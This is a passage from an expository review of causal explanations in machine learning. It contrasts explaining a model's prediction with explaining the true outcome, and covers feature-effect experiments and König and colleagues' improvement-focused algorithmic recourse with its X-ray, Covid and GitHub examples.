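A feature that stands in for a missing cause can also affect the prediction. If the records contained the marker but not the opacity or the hospital, the best prediction would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 when the marker changed from 0 to 1. Cheng and colleagues accept such a proxy as a substitute for the hidden cause. That may be reasonable when judging whether a model relies on relevant information, but changing the marker on a film would not affect the patient.

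Cheng and colleagues tested these ideas on randomly generated causal graphs. With no missing variables, features with nonzero effects matched the direct causes about 93–99% of the time. The match fell to 84–99% when some variables were missing but had a related feature in the data, and to 69–86% when direct causes were missing altogether. These figures appear to measure the share of true causes found, not how many false ones a method lists.

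Another of their experiments shows why effects on the prediction are useful even to someone interested in the world. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on simulated insurance records to predict the cost of damage to a policyholder's car. Both models were 98.6% accurate. The six largest effects in the logistic regression all belonged to direct causes of the cost, such as theft and the amount of damage. In the random forest, only three of the six largest did. An expert who knew the real causes could prefer the logistic regression, but a ranking by association with the true cost would not distinguish the models.

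The condition that no feature is an effect of the label fails for many medical images, because diseases cause the signs on them. But it may hold if the label records a person's judgement of the image. For example, painting an opacity on a film might change the diagnosis of a radiologist who saw only the film. One therefore has to know how the label was produced before interpreting an effect on Ŷ as an effect on the true label.

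### Changing a decision or an outcome

People often want to know how to change an unfavourable decision, and researchers call advice on doing so algorithmic recourse. Chen and colleagues treat the loan applicant's question as one about the bank's model, but an applicant can change the model's prediction without becoming more likely to repay.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a favourable change in the true label "improvement". In their example, a hospital admits visitors only if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Taking cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and change the prediction, but won't change whether the visitor is infected. Vaccination can reduce the risk of infection.

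The X-ray example completely separates explaining the prediction from explaining the true label. In this example, a patient from hospital 1 has the disease, and the classifier labels their X-ray positive.

| Change | Prediction | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Restamp the film with marker 0 | Negative | 1 |
| Cure the patient and take a new film | Positive | 0 |
| Suppose the patient had come from hospital 0's district | Negative | 0.25 |

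The last probability is a counterfactual. Because the patient is ill, ε must have been below 0.8. The patient would also have been ill in the other district only if ε was below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.8 given that it was below 0.8. If we based a recommendation on the prediction alone, we would recommend the new stamp because it is the easiest change, but it would not help the patient.

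König and colleagues put both Y and Ŷ in the causal graph. With Y = 1 as the good outcome, their method finds the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 after do(a) | x) ≥ γ,

where x is what we know about the person and γ is the required probability of improvement. Any useful action has to change a cause of Y, so the method ignores symptoms and other effects.

Improvement can also lead to acceptance. Suppose a model's scores lie between 0 and 1, it accepts people who score above a threshold t, and its average score after the action equals the probability of improvement γ. If a share η of people are accepted, the average score cannot exceed η + (1 − η)t. Therefore

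η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of people who take the action get a favourable decision. König and colleagues prove that an optimal model remains accurate enough to give this guarantee for groups of similar people if there are no hidden confounders and the action leads to cases like those in the original data. For a guarantee for one person, they use a second predictor that accounts for the person's earlier features and the action.

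They compared their method with two that aim only at acceptance: ordinary counterfactual explanations, which ignore causal relations, and causal recourse, which accounts for relations among the features but leaves out Y. They used four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people on each. In the three datasets where people could change effects of Y, improvement rates were close to zero for the acceptance methods, while the new method reliably produced improvement.

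One dataset simulated a model that used GitHub profiles to identify senior programmers. The acceptance methods only recommended changes to the profile, such as adding more commits, while the improvement method recommended getting a degree or more experience. In another dataset, every feature caused Y, so the acceptance methods had no misleading features to exploit. Causal recourse still produced improvement only about half the time, because it aimed for a predicted score of 0.5.

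All the methods achieved their target acceptance rates with the original model. Other models of similar accuracy, trained on the same data, often rejected people who had followed the acceptance methods' advice. Acceptance rates for the improvement method hardly changed. Following its recommendations took more effort, though, since earning a degree takes longer than editing a profile.

König and colleagues obtained these results by giving the method correct causal knowledge, which they acknowledge is rarely available. If the graph is wrong, the advice can be wrong too. The word "improvement" can also mislead, because *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) includes a related method that requires a minimum improvement in the model's score, which need not mean a better outcome.

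Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs a different explanation. König and colleagues describe a person who is refused entry to an event because a Covid model relies on a spurious association with their country of origin. Advice to get vaccinated could help the person get in, but it would hide the reason for the rejection. The researchers recommend also telling the person that the prediction would have been lower for a different country. Their earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), likewise separates auditing a model from advising people what to do.

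### What users need to know

Researchers mostly agree once someone specifies whether to explain the prediction or the true label. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer removing unused features needs to know what the model depends on, and Chen and colleagues accept that a biologist cares more about genes than about a particular model. Tull and colleagues call it crucial to distinguish the causal structure that a neural network induces from the causal structure of what the network is about.

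The disagreement is over which question people usually have in mind. Chen and colleagues believe that most applications of explainable AI call for explanations of the model. Haufe and colleagues believe that people usually draw conclusions about the world from an explanation, even if its designers meant it to describe only the model. Both claims are about users, but none of the experiments above involved users. Kelly and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether clinicians consider their altered scans useful for auditing.

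A study could test these claims by giving radiologists a classifier with a known fault, such as reliance on a hospital marker. The researchers would first ask the radiologists what they wanted to know, then randomly assign them an explanation of the prediction, an explanation of the true label, both or neither. They could measure how many radiologists found the fault, how many correctly judged when to trust the classifier, and how many drew false conclusions about the disease. The results would support Haufe and colleagues' concern if radiologists who saw an explanation of the prediction often mistook the marker for a sign of illness, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' rule if those who saw an explanation of the true label approved the faulty classifier.

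Simulations could also score every method against two correct answers instead of one. In the gene test, for instance, researchers know both which genes produce the response and which genes the model uses. Using both lists would show how much less accurately a method describes the model in exchange for describing the data better, and whether a pair of explanations does better than a single compromise.
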